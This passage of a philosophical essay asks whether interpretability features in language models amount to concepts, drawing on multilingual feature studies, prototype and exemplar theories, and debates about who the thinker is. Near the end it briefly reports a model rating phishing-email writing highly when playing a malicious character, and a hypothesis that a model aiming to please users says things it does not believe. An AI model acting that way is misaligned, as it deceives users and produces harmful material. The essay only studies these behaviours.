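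Features might be only bundles of detectors for familiar forms, in which case they should not respond to a drawing style or language for which they have no detector. The context-dependent "eye" feature does fairly well on this test, since similar features responded to an SVG dog that a person had drawn by hand. OpenAI also reports that CLIP recognizes objects unusually well in sketches, cartoons and statues. But CLIP's neurons had clear limits with languages. A "positivity" neuron responded to "Merci", "Danke" and the Indonesian word "Selamat", yet Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP understood a word in a non-Latin script, though it could tell that a word was Arabic or Chinese.

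*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) discusses a more demanding case, in which researchers take a model trained only on text and add a component that turns pictures into inputs for it. The combined system does well on tasks involving images, even when the language model's weights stay fixed. A model with fixed weights can't have learned a new picture detector, so it must be using representations it developed for text. However, the added component may account for much of this performance by turning each picture into something close to a verbal description.

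A feature that responds to both French and English could be a bundle of separate detectors that share a unit but have separate effects. In that case, we would not expect a change based on an English prompt to produce the right French answer. The antonym experiments, where it did, are therefore much better evidence against a bundle than any list of inputs that activate a feature.

Bogdanov and Huang ran a broader test on five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using math problems that each model could solve in six languages. For each pair of languages, they found the features that were active in both, replaced their values in one language with their values in the other, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In most comparisons, values from the same problem in another language changed the probabilities less than values from a different problem. But two languages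 shared about 90% of active features in a Gemma model, compared with 4–6% in a Llama model of similar size.

They also trained a second set of SAEs to respond similarly to the same problem in different languages. The new features responded more similarly across languages in nearly every layer of every model. In Gemma, however, swapping their values between languages was more disruptive than swapping the first set's values at all 16 layers tested. A feature can therefore respond to the same content in two languages even if its value in one is not a good substitute for its value in the other.

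### Translated text

Training data includes translated books, bilingual websites and dictionaries. From these, a model could learn to connect "bridge" with the French "pont" much as it connects "salt" with "pepper". If this explains the shared features, models trained on few translations should have few shared features.

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained models with different proportions of translated sentences and found only a minimal effect on how closely the models' representations of different languages matched. Translations may have sped up sharing early in training, and they reduced the number of neurons specific to one language. But translations are hard to remove completely. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a model trained on nine languages with no translated text deliberately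 included, but a small amount still got into the data.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) avoids most of this problem by comparing models that each learned a single language. The researchers found a rotation R that turns an English model's activations into approximately those of a German model on the same sentence:

h(German) ≈ R h(English)

A rotation leaves all distances and angles unchanged, so it can closely match two arrangements of points only if their shapes are already similar. The researchers used translated sentences to find the rotation, but neither model learned from those sentences. When they put a rotated English activation into the German model during a factual question, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer. The match was closer for more closely related languages, which suggests that part of it comes from similarities between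 the languages and not only from what people use them to describe.

Even if translations had produced the shared features, that would explain only how the model learned them. Many people learn foreign words from a dictionary and later use them without thinking of the translation.

### Thinking in English

Another possibility is that models turn everything into English. A feature would then respond to "桥" because the model had internally translated it as "bridge", and a seemingly abstract feature would only be detecting an English word. MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* describes an English-dominant model as thinking about Chinese text in English before it answers in Chinese, and reports a similar tendency with code and math problems.

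In *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) examined this with the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens. The logit lens takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the table the model normally uses to choose its next word. As Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed English words for the nouns "eau", "lac" and "soleil" (water, lake and sun), but not for other parts of speech. Models trained on a less diverse mixture of languages used English more.

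The logit lens can only output words. If a model represented water in a way that belonged to no language, the lens would still output the nearest word, which in a model trained mostly on English would often be "water". The lens therefore can't distinguish a translation into English from a neutral representation that happens to be close to English. The antonym study found middle-layer features that fall between these two cases. They worked in all three languages but had stronger direct connections to English words, so English seems to be the default when the model turns a representation into output.

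Models without a dominant language provide better evidence of sharing across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the mix of languages in the training data and found shared representations even when neither English nor any other language was dominant. The separately trained German model in the rotation experiment also had no English to translate into. Translating into English internally may explain some of the sharing in English-dominant models, but it can't explain sharing in general.

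One could test directly whether a model links Spanish text to images through English words by using distinctions that English words don't make. Spanish has "murciélago" for the animal and "bate" for the baseball bat, while English has "bat" for both. A model that relied on the English word should sometimes confuse them, for instance by associating a "murciélago" with sport. If it had separate features for the two throughout its middle layers, and each responded to the right photographs, the English word couldn't be what the Spanish texts and the photographs had in common.

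### Concept cells and the amodality dispute

The argument from invariance assumes that human concepts are amodal, or independent of any form of input. Cognitive scientists disagree about this. On the amodal view, BRIDGE is like a word in an inner language, connected to vision and hearing but not itself visual or auditory. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and others think instead that concepts are built from the systems we use to perceive and act. On their view, thinking about a bridge partly involves re-creating the experience of seeing one or walking across one, and there is no separate inner word for it.

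The dispute is related to William Molyneux's seventeenth-century question to John Locke about whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by looking if he gained his sight. As Schwettmann explains, a positive answer would suggest that people have amodal representations of objects before they learn to connect the senses. In 2011, researchers reported that people who had just gained their sight through surgery could not do this immediately, but learned to within days. Both sides can explain the quick learning. The patients may have learned to connect what they saw to an existing amodal concept, or they may have formed visual representations and linked them to those from touch.

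Some neurons in the human brain respond to the same person in both pictures and words, which is consistent with the amodal view but doesn't establish it. In 2005, researchers recording from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients reported a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, but not to other names. Later work found similar responses to spoken names. Researchers call such neurons concept cells, and Goh and colleagues present CLIP's Spider-Man neuron as their artificial counterpart. The responses alone don't show whether such a cell is an amodal symbol for the person or a junction that links a visual representation with a verbal one.

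A patient's Halle Berry cell fires at the actress's written name, just as a CLIP neuron fires at the word "pizza", but the patient doesn't mistake the name for the person. Other parts of the brain must keep track of whether the patient is looking at a person, a drawing or a name. Someone can therefore have a concept even if their representation of it doesn't distinguish the thing from its name, provided that the rest of the system does. CLIP is bad at making this distinction, which leaves it open to typographic attacks, but that is a fault in the system and not necessarily in the neuron.

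The patients could recognise Halle Berry, talk about her and answer questions about her, so it was clear without the cell that they had a concept of her. The cell was evidence about how the brain does this. With a language model, some people want to use the invariant feature to help show that the model has a concept at all, which is a much stronger conclusion to draw from it.

### How far invariance answers the detector objection

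A feature that responds to "bridge", "桥" and a photograph of a bridge is not just a detector for a string of letters, so this invariance rules out the crudest version of the detector objection. The feature has also discarded almost everything about how the bridge was presented, which fits Dretske's idea that forming a concept involves discarding information.

But invariance is neither sufficient nor necessary for a detector to be a concept. Even the imaginary "fog" unit responds to the bridge in every language. And someone who reads no Chinese can have the concept BRIDGE without responding to "桥", as can someone who has never seen a picture. So Karne's features could still be concepts even though they missed sentences in Serbian Cyrillic. The misses count against the narrower claim that these features respond to the subject in their label however someone writes about it.

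The interventions on the antonym circuit are more relevant to the objection because they concern what the network does after a feature fires. The network applied the same operation to the same "small" representation whether the question was in English, French or Chinese, and the researchers could change the operation without changing the representation it applied to. This is a modest example of the recombination that Evans required, unlike the fixed response of the "fog" unit. Finding an antonym is simple, though, and more complicated reasoning doesn't always carry over between languages. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues) starts from the observation that models can answer a multi-step question in English and fail on the same question in another language.

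Suppose a "Texas" feature fires when a model reads about Dallas in either English or Chinese, but leads to "Austin" only in English. The feature would detect Texas equally well in both languages, but it would lack most of its inferential role in Chinese. Researchers could check for this by repeating the Dallas experiment in Chinese, substituting "California" features taken from an English sentence, and seeing whether the model gives the Chinese name for Sacramento.

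## Graded activations and the psychological theories of concepts

Features fire to different degrees. For example, the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature fires only weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. People's categories are graded too, since most of us think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Psychologists have proposed several theories of concepts to explain such judgements, and the similarity might suggest that graded features are concepts of the kind these theories describe.

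These theories replaced the classical theory, on which a concept is a definition. BACHELOR would consist of UNMARRIED and MAN, and every unmarried man would be as much a bachelor as any other. People consider apples more typical fruit than plums, and they are quicker to confirm that apples are fruit. The classical theory is consistent with such findings but does not explain them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) also mentions that people recall typical examples more often and more readily extend new facts about a typical member to the whole category.

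### Prototypes and exemplars

On the prototype theory, a concept is a summary of a category's members. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (2024) describes the summary as having features that are frequent or average among the members. A new thing goes into the category with the closest prototype. One simple measure of closeness is

similarity(x, p) = exp(−Σₖ wₖ |xₖ − pₖ|)

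where xₖ is the thing's value on property k, pₖ is the prototype's value, and wₖ is how much that property counts. The theory predicts that a robin will seem more typical than a penguin because it is closer to the summary on properties that count, such as flying.

According to the exemplar theory, people store individual cases instead of a summary of each category. They compare a new thing with every stored case and add up the similarities for each category. A single unusual case can therefore change how someone sorts things that resemble it.

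Suppose a forager has learned that mushrooms with caps 1, 2, 3 and 10 centimetres wide are safe, and that mushrooms with caps 5, 6, 7 and 8 centimetres wide are poisonous. She then finds one with an 11-centimetre cap. The average safe cap is 4 centimetres wide and the average poisonous one 6.5, so the new mushroom is closer to the poisonous prototype. With a weight of 1, the exemplar sums are

safe: e⁻¹ + e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁹ + e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.368

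poisonous: e⁻³ + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.077

The exemplar model favours "safe", with about 83% of the total, because of the one large safe mushroom. The prototype model would misclassify even that mushroom, which the forager has already learned about. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same contrast in a task with exceptions, where an exemplar model could fit the correct answers perfectly but a prototype model could not.

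Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer introduced the exemplar theory in 1978. According to *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023), their 32 participants sorted each new item partly by how closely it resembled particular items they had already learned, and by how many such items there were. Critics doubt that people store every example they meet. But *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) argues that, technically, exemplar and prototype theories differ only in how many points represent a category, so a mind could use a few well-chosen points.

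A linear feature looks more like a prototype than a set of exemplars. The squared distance between an activation vector h and a prototype p is

‖h − p‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖p‖² − 2(p · h)

If all the activation vectors have about the same length, the one with the largest dot product with p is also the closest to p. A feature's activation would then measure how close a vector is to a summary.

However, the method partly guarantees this resemblance. A linear probe always draws a flat boundary, and so does a rule that picks the nearer of two prototypes. A network that stored individual cases could also look prototype-like through a probe if a flat boundary separated the categories. The mushrooms would be a better test because no single cut-off in width separates safe from poisonous ones. If a network sorted them correctly but every linear probe for "safe" failed, the network would have to use something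 other than one prototype per category.

### What an activation level measures

Beckmann and Queloz think the meaning of a graded activation depends on the feature. For a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness or redness, a higher activation may mean that the thing described has more of it. But nothing can be 40% the Golden Gate Bridge, so for particular objects and all-or-nothing properties, they interpret the activation as how much evidence the input gives for the thing, or how salient the input makes it for predicting the next token.

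Evidence and salience can come apart, and both differ from typicality. The table shows what each interpretation predicts for a "bird" feature.

| Text | Typicality | Evidence | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The vet confirmed that it was a penguin" | lower | higher | higher |
| "It might have been a robin" | higher | lower | higher |
| "The lease, which had a robin on its letterhead, set the rent at" | higher | higher | lower |

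A researcher who compared a bird feature's activations on only "robin" and "penguin" could easily confuse typicality with usefulness for prediction. Robins are typical birds, but text about robins may also mention birds more often, which would make the feature more useful for predicting the next word.

Probe outputs need similar care. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. They based their definition of a concept on prototype theory, but labelled each training text as either containing the concept or not, and they count a probability above 0.5 as a sign that the concept is present. An output of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that a character is very ambitious. A text about a character whose ambition is mild but unmistakable should also score close to 1.

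In one of their stories, the "ambition" probe's output rose above 0.5 when a sentence implied ambition and fell again once the text moved on. The character was presumably still ambitious, so the output seems to have followed what the text was about at that moment, which fits salience better than degree.

Even if a feature's activations matched human typicality ratings exactly, they wouldn't reveal the structure of a concept, because people rate some examples as better than others even when they know the concept's definition. In a 1983 study, Sharon Lee Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, though the same people agree that a number is either odd or not.

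An "odd number" feature might have an activation of 0.9 for the number 3 and 0.4 for 447. If a later component treated any value above 0.2 as odd, the network would apply a strict rule despite the graded activations. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to vary the activation and see whether the network's answers changed gradually or all at once.

### Whether models and people agree about typicality

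In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. They grouped the items by how similarly the models represented them, then compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

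Agreement about typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item was to its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the resulting order with people's typicality ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders matched, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. BERT's correlation was 0.38, but most models' were below 0.2.

SAE features did no better when Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) repeated the comparison in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, using the number of active features two words shared. For most categories, the correlation with human typicality was close to zero. Their main results come from a model with 270 million parameters, but models with up to 27 billion showed broadly similar trends.

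This is weaker evidence against a graded "bird" feature than it may appear, because Bolik and colleagues counted only whether each feature was active. If a "bird" feature fired at 8 on "robin" and at 5 on "penguin", they would have counted it as active for both. Closeness to the word "bird" is also a crude measure of typicality, because it combines all the ways two words can be similar. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* instead defines typicality as an item's position along an axis for the category, with the most typical members at the extreme.

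A 2025 study suggests that a better choice of representation and direction makes a large difference. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. The prompt began with worked examples about other things. The model was right 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% with 24. The researchers recorded its activations just before it answered, which avoided the ambiguity of single words such as "bat".

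They used these activations to predict several kinds of human judgement:

- On pairs of words that people had rated for similarity, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.
- When people chose the odd one out of three pictured objects, the activations predicted their choice 52.4% of the time. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and people's disagreements with each other set a ceiling of 67.7%.
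- On 52 scales, such as the size of animals, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82.

The last result is the most relevant to features, because each scale is a direction. To get a scale for animal size, Xu and colleagues subtracted the activations for an ant from those for a whale, then ranked the other animals along the resulting direction. The same method could test typicality more fairly. Researchers could subtract the activations for a very atypical bird from those for a very typical one, then check whether the remaining birds are ordered along that direction as people rank them by typicality.

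The activations also predicted which of 23 categories each of 962 objects belonged to. Assigning each object to the category with the nearest average activations was 90.6% accurate, and a rule based on the nearest individual objects did about as well. So the study supports human-like categories in the model but doesn't favour prototypes over exemplars. The model differed most from people on colour and texture, as one might expect of a model trained only on text. Xu and colleagues also warn that a model may not use these representations when it writes ordinary text.

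Researchers can also test typicality through behaviour. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested whether models assigned a higher probability to a sentence such as "a robin is a type of bird" when the example came more readily to people's minds. The models did so more reliably when the examples being compared differed greatly in how readily they came to mind. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was almost 20% higher for the pairs with the largest differences than for those with the smallest.

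When models have to name an example themselves, their answers concentrate on one example far more than people's do. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) prompted 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, eight times per category. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "carrot" 92% of those for vegetables. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. Word frequency doesn't explain which answers were most frequent, since "potato" is a more common word than "carrot" but made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers.

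In models whose intermediate versions are public, Parikh found that the largest step towards the shared answers came when developers fine-tuned them on example responses. The preference for "oak" may therefore reflect how a chatbot learns to answer questions more than how it represents trees, so it may not show that oak is the models' prototype of a tree.

### Compression and fine distinctions

Shani and colleagues explain the weak typicality results by a trade-off between compression and meaning. Dividing things into a few large groups saves information but loses the differences within each group. They score a set of groups by

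L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is how much someone learns about an item's identity from being told its group. If eight items are split into two groups of four, learning the group narrows eight possibilities to four, so the complexity is 1 bit. If every item has its own group, the complexity is 3 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group, and β is the weight given to distortion.

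The models' groups scored lower than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" distinctions useful for flexible reasoning.

The low scores are weak evidence that models miss fine distinctions people make, because the comparison favours the models. Distortion depends on distances in a model's own activation space, and the method that produced the models' groups works by making those distances small. Human categories would probably score worse even if the model represented every distinction that people make. Lower scores also weren't associated with better performance on a standard test of knowledge. The weak typicality correlations are more direct evidence of missing distinctions, though the reservations about how the researchers measured them still apply.

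### Raccoons and coffeepots

People don't always categorize things by similarity. The psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that surgeons had altered to look and smell like a skunk. The youngest tended to say it was now a skunk, but older children said it was still a raccoon, as most adults do. When the story was about a coffeepot turned into a bird feeder, people accepted that it had become a bird feeder.

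The theory-theory explains this by treating concepts as parts of small theories about the world. Someone with the concept RACCOON believes that an animal's parentage and inner biology cause its appearance, so changing the appearance leaves the cause in place. A coffeepot has no such inner nature, and its use matters instead. A prototype theorist could add "has raccoon parents" to the summary and give it a large weight, but would then have to explain why origins count so much for raccoons and so little for coffeepots. Beliefs about causes are the obvious candidate.

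Language models often give the adult answers. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) includes a response in which the raccoon was still a raccoon because its genetic makeup hadn't changed, and the coffeepot had become a bird feeder because it had a new purpose. In another response, the animal was both a skunk and a raccoon. In *You are what you're for* (2023), Zhang, She and colleagues gave similar stories to two early models, GPT-3 and BLOOM. What a thing was for and what it was made of affected the models' answers more than what it looked like.

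Keil's stories are famous, so a model's training data may include both the stories and psychologists' explanations of them. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) used less familiar material about mops, pencils and whistles, based on a theory of how an object's history, form and use affect what people call it. GPT-3's answers didn't follow the human pattern, but GPT-4's showed some evidence of the causal structure the theory proposes.

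Models that handle images may rely more on appearance. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed five such models an object with an invented name, then an altered version, and asked whether the name still applied. Like people, the models were more sensitive to changes in shape than in texture, but they kept applying names to altered objects when people no longer did. This isn't quite Keil's test, because the pictures didn't show what had caused the change.

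Correct answers don't show that a network contains anything like a theory. A model could simply associate stories about surgery with the answer "still a raccoon". A better test would look for separate representations of an animal's parentage and its appearance, and then change each one:

- Changing the parentage from raccoon to skunk should change what the model calls the animal and what it expects the animal's young to look like.
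- Changing only the appearance should change what a passer-by would call the animal, but not what its young will look like.
- For the coffeepot, changing the use should matter much more than changing the origin.

No interpretability study seems to have found this whole pattern. The swaps between Texas and California showed that a model can draw conclusions from an internal premise, but the premise was about geography, not causes. The "code error" feature comes a little closer, since bugs cause error messages and steering the feature made the model produce one. But that is a single causal link, and a theory of animals or computer programs would need many more.

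### The pet fish problem

Prototypes don't combine into complex concepts as well as concepts have to. A goldfish is an excellent example of a pet fish, but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. People also expect pet fish to be brightly coloured, which they don't expect of pets or of fish in general. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used such cases to argue that concepts can't be prototypes. Some complex concepts, such as CHAIRS THAT WERE PURCHASED ON A WEDNESDAY, don't seem to have a prototype at all.

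Graded features would face the same problem if a network combined them by simple arithmetic. Suppose the activations are as follows:

| | "Pet" | "Fish" | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goldfish | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Trout | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Adding the two activations ranks the trout as the best pet fish. Taking the lower of the two ranks the goldfish first but gives it a score of only 0.4, though most people would consider it a nearly perfect example.

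A transformer could combine words in a third way. Hill (2024), in *Why transformers are obviously good models of language*, proposes that the vector a model first assigns to a word reflects the word's prototypical meaning. Later layers could then adjust "fish" to suit "pet", using whatever the model has learned about goldfish. This would explain the bright colours, but the representation of PET FISH would then depend on more than its parts and their arrangement, so it would not be compositional.

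Bolik and colleagues found that when an adjective was added to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", typically between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active on the noun alone no longer fired. They regard this as a failure to compose, because a yellow shovel is just as much a shovel as any other.

A good system may need some loss, since someone thinking about a pet fish should set aside part of what is typical of fish, such as living in the sea. But being yellow should change very little about a shovel, so the losses still look too large. Absorption is unlikely to be the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed similar trends. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier, so the model may already have used their information.

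Defenders of prototypes often reply that a prototype is only part of a concept, which also has a core that combines with other cores and guides more careful judgements. On this view, the graded activations of a "fish" feature could match typicality ratings without explaining how the feature combines with others.

### Whether "concept" names a single kind of thing

The philosopher Edouard Machery draws a more radical conclusion from the evidence for several kinds of structure. He argues that if concepts are a real scientific kind, they should share many properties beyond those we use to identify them. Psychologists may need prototypes, theories and other representations to explain different abilities, but he thinks these have too little in common to form a single kind. He therefore recommends dropping the term "concept" and calling each kind of representation by its own name.

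A single neural network might contain a direction whose activation is higher for more typical birds, stored representations of individual birds, and a circuit for reasoning about ancestry. On Machery's view, researchers should describe each of these and stop asking which one is the concept BIRD.

Pluralists accept this variety but keep the term "concept". In one version, a concept has an unstructured core that fixes what it refers to, with a prototype and a theory attached. In another, the prototype and the theory are each a concept, so a person has several concepts of cats. It is then hard to say what makes them all concepts of cats, because a prototype might exclude a hairless, three-legged cat that a biological theory would include, and the two would then refer to different sets of animals. Other critics of Machery answer that a kind can be useful in science because of what its members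 do, even if they differ in structure.

Interventions could help show how much of this dispute applies to a particular model. Suppose researchers suppressed a "bird" feature and then asked the model to name a typical bird, the class a penguin belongs to, and what would hatch from a robin's egg. If all the answers got worse, the feature would be a good candidate for a core shared by the model's different kinds of knowledge about birds. If only the answer about a typical bird got worse, Machery's advice to name the kinds of knowledge separately would suit that model better.

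## Whether the concept belongs to the feature, the model or the character

If suppressing a "bird" feature made a model worse at every question about birds, the feature would clearly matter, but the model would still be what answers the questions. Most of the philosophers' conditions raise the same problem, because they apply to a thinker, and a feature is only a part of whatever meets or fails them. Evans's generality constraint is about what a thinker can think, and Brandom and Peacocke ask which inferences a thinker would make.

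### Persons and their parts

In 1969, Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of explaining what people do. If a woman ducks, a personal explanation is that she saw a ball coming and didn't want it to hit her. A subpersonal explanation describes how parts of her visual system computed the ball's distance. Drayson emphasises in *The personal/subpersonal distinction* that Dennett counted both kinds of explanation as psychological. Psychologists had begun to break abilities such as seeing depth into smaller ones, crediting each to a subsystem that "discriminates" or "evaluates", and Dennett wanted to defend this practice.

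Critics replied that only whole persons do such things, and that saying part of a brain judges distances is as mistaken as saying that the atoms in water are wet. They called this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They also complained that explaining an intelligent agent by smaller intelligent agents inside it leads to a regress. Dennett answered that there is no regress if each subsystem is simpler than the one it helps to explain, since the explanation ends in parts that need no mental description. His reply to the first complaint, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, was that parts of our brains turn out to do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing", and that this justifies stretching the words to cover them.

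The mereological objection is a good one against saying that a "Texas" feature has the concept TEXAS. A direction in activation space does nothing much like thinking about Texas, so Dennett's reply wouldn't help. But saying that the feature is the concept TEXAS is a different claim. If concepts are mental representations, they are parts of thinkers, and the thinker has them. A feature could then be a concept without having one, just as a heart doesn't itself have a heart.

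Another school of philosophers, the Pittsburgh school, gives a more radical reason to distinguish features from concepts. For John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby, a personal explanation shows that what someone thought or did was reasonable in light of her other beliefs and desires. They don't think an account of mechanisms could show this, however detailed. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, argues that mental causation is visible only at the personal level, but adds that this doesn't interfere with subpersonal psychology. On this view, researchers could map every feature in a model without finding a concept. This seems too strong, given that replacing "Texas" features with "California" ones changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento. Hornsby could reply that we see this as a changed premise only because we had already decided to treat the model as reasoning.

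### Information that a thinker can't use

Even if concepts are parts of thinkers, not every representation inside a thinker is one of her concepts. English speakers pronounce the plural ending as "s" in "cats" but as "z" in "dogs", depending on whether their vocal cords vibrate during the sound before it. They get this right even with invented words, so they seem to have stored a rule. But few could state the rule, and a speaker can follow it without having the concept VOCAL CORD.

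Stephen Stich called states like this subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. The rules of grammar guide a speaker's sentences, but she can't report them or use them as premises. Early vision similarly computes edges from differences in light without giving the viewer beliefs about the equations involved. Stich thought beliefs, by contrast, are consciously accessible and can combine with one another in inference.

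Drayson warns that many writers now say "subpersonal" when they mean "subdoxastic". Every feature is subpersonal in the sense that it belongs to an explanation in terms of parts. But Stich thought beliefs were also states of subsystems, so a state can be part of a subpersonal explanation and still be a belief. So the fact that a feature is only a part of the model doesn't show that it isn't a concept. One has to find out whether the feature is subdoxastic, meaning cut off from what the model can report and reason about.

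Conscious awareness would be a poor test of this, because nobody knows how to detect it in a model and because people can believe things they have never consciously considered. Most people, for example, believe that oranges aren't green without ever having thought about it. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* describes integration as an alternative. By that test, someone has this belief if, for instance, she doesn't pick oranges when asked for green fruit.

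Researchers can test whether a representation is integrated with a model's reasoning. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude, it drew different conclusions but kept writing in the same language. The swapped representation was therefore integrated with Claude's reasoning, while whatever controlled the writing looks more like a speaker's grammar.

### What could be the thinker

With people, it's usually obvious who has the concept. With a language model there are several candidates, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare:

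| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the architecture and weights | its behaviour varies enormously between conversations |
| Physical instance | hardware running the model | one conversation can use several servers, and one server can handle many conversations |
| Virtual instance | the model as it runs in one conversation | its character may change partway through |
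| Thread | a conversation, even if another model takes over | the new model doesn't inherit the old one's internal states |
| Persona | a stable character with its own values and traits | it may begin mid-conversation, with access to an earlier character's states |

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any thinker lasts through a conversation, because little besides the transcript connects one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention heads carry forward much more than the transcript. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token, 8 heads in each of its 80 layers can draw on the 100 earlier positions, which makes 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections. Claude's plan to end a line with "rabbit" persisted in this way. A different model taking over after "His hunger" would have had the same words but might have planned another rhyme.

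A character can also persist through these connections. Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had begun to talk as if it were conscious. They edited the stored activations for the model's earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged, and asked the model ten times who it was. It always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original activations and a language model with the edited ones. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that a character is more than a pattern in the text.

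Whether the feature, the model or the character is the owner may matter less for concepts than for beliefs or preferences. Beckmann and Butlin report work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. When the model plays its usual assistant, the direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but it becomes strongly active for phishing when the model plays a malicious character. The two characters can disagree about the value of phishing only if both can think about it. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that characters largely share circuitry. If so, it makes sense to credit the concepts to the model, even if the preferences belong to a character.

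A model may have a concept that its character lacks. To play Charles Darwin convincingly, a model shouldn't mention DNA, because nobody knew its role in heredity in Darwin's lifetime. But the model may have to represent DNA to keep it out of the conversation. An active "DNA" feature would then be evidence about the model's concepts, but not about the character's.

All of this assumes that there are thoughts for the concepts to be parts of. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. According to interpretationism, one view they consider, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. According to representationalism, another, it also needs internal states that play the right roles. Coding agents that plan, test and revise their work seem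 to behave as if they had beliefs and desires, though their goals come from the user.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability, since a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They suggest that each session might be a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the variety, in which case the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Either way, instability is a bigger problem for beliefs than for concepts, because a man who changes his mind about Texas every hour is still thinking about Texas.

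### Representations and tacit knowledge

One cautious option is to say that models have representations without saying that there is a thinker who has them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes subpersonal representations, such as a map in an animal's brain, as paradigm cases and stays neutral on whether a model's representations are concepts or beliefs. Yetman's conditions for representation resemble the information and use conditions, except that the behaviour a state supports must be robust but needn't be successful. For example, someone who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round still has a map, although she will consistently get lost.

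Yetman argues mainly that the alternative, a giant table of memorised inputs and outputs, can't explain what models do. When researchers removed a quarter of the possible games from Othello-GPT's training data, 99.98% of its moves were still legal, compared with 99.99% before. Researchers also showed a GPT model 60 examples pairing colour names with numerical codes, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The model scored 36% when they rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pairing but kept the relations between colours, and 13% when they scrambled the pairings at random. A table of memorised pairings should have failed in both cases.

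These results are evidence of representations, but a subdoxastic state could also meet Yetman's conditions. The plural rule, for example, carries information about sounds and helps produce robust behaviour, but it doesn't give the speaker a concept of what it represents.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes that models have tacit knowledge, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. It requires more than behaving as if one followed a rule, but less than having the rule written down inside. Suppose a network correctly completes many sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and many about the Brandenburg Gate with "Berlin". Davies sets three conditions for saying that it tacitly knows where they are:

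1. The inputs and outputs must have meanings.
2. A single internal mechanism, or causal common factor, must be responsible for all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, and another for all those about the Brandenburg Gate.
3. The inputs about each landmark must share some internal property that engages the right mechanism.

A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers but would fail the second condition. Researchers can distinguish it from a network that uses a common factor by intervening, because changing the common factor should change every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorised sentence should affect only that sentence.

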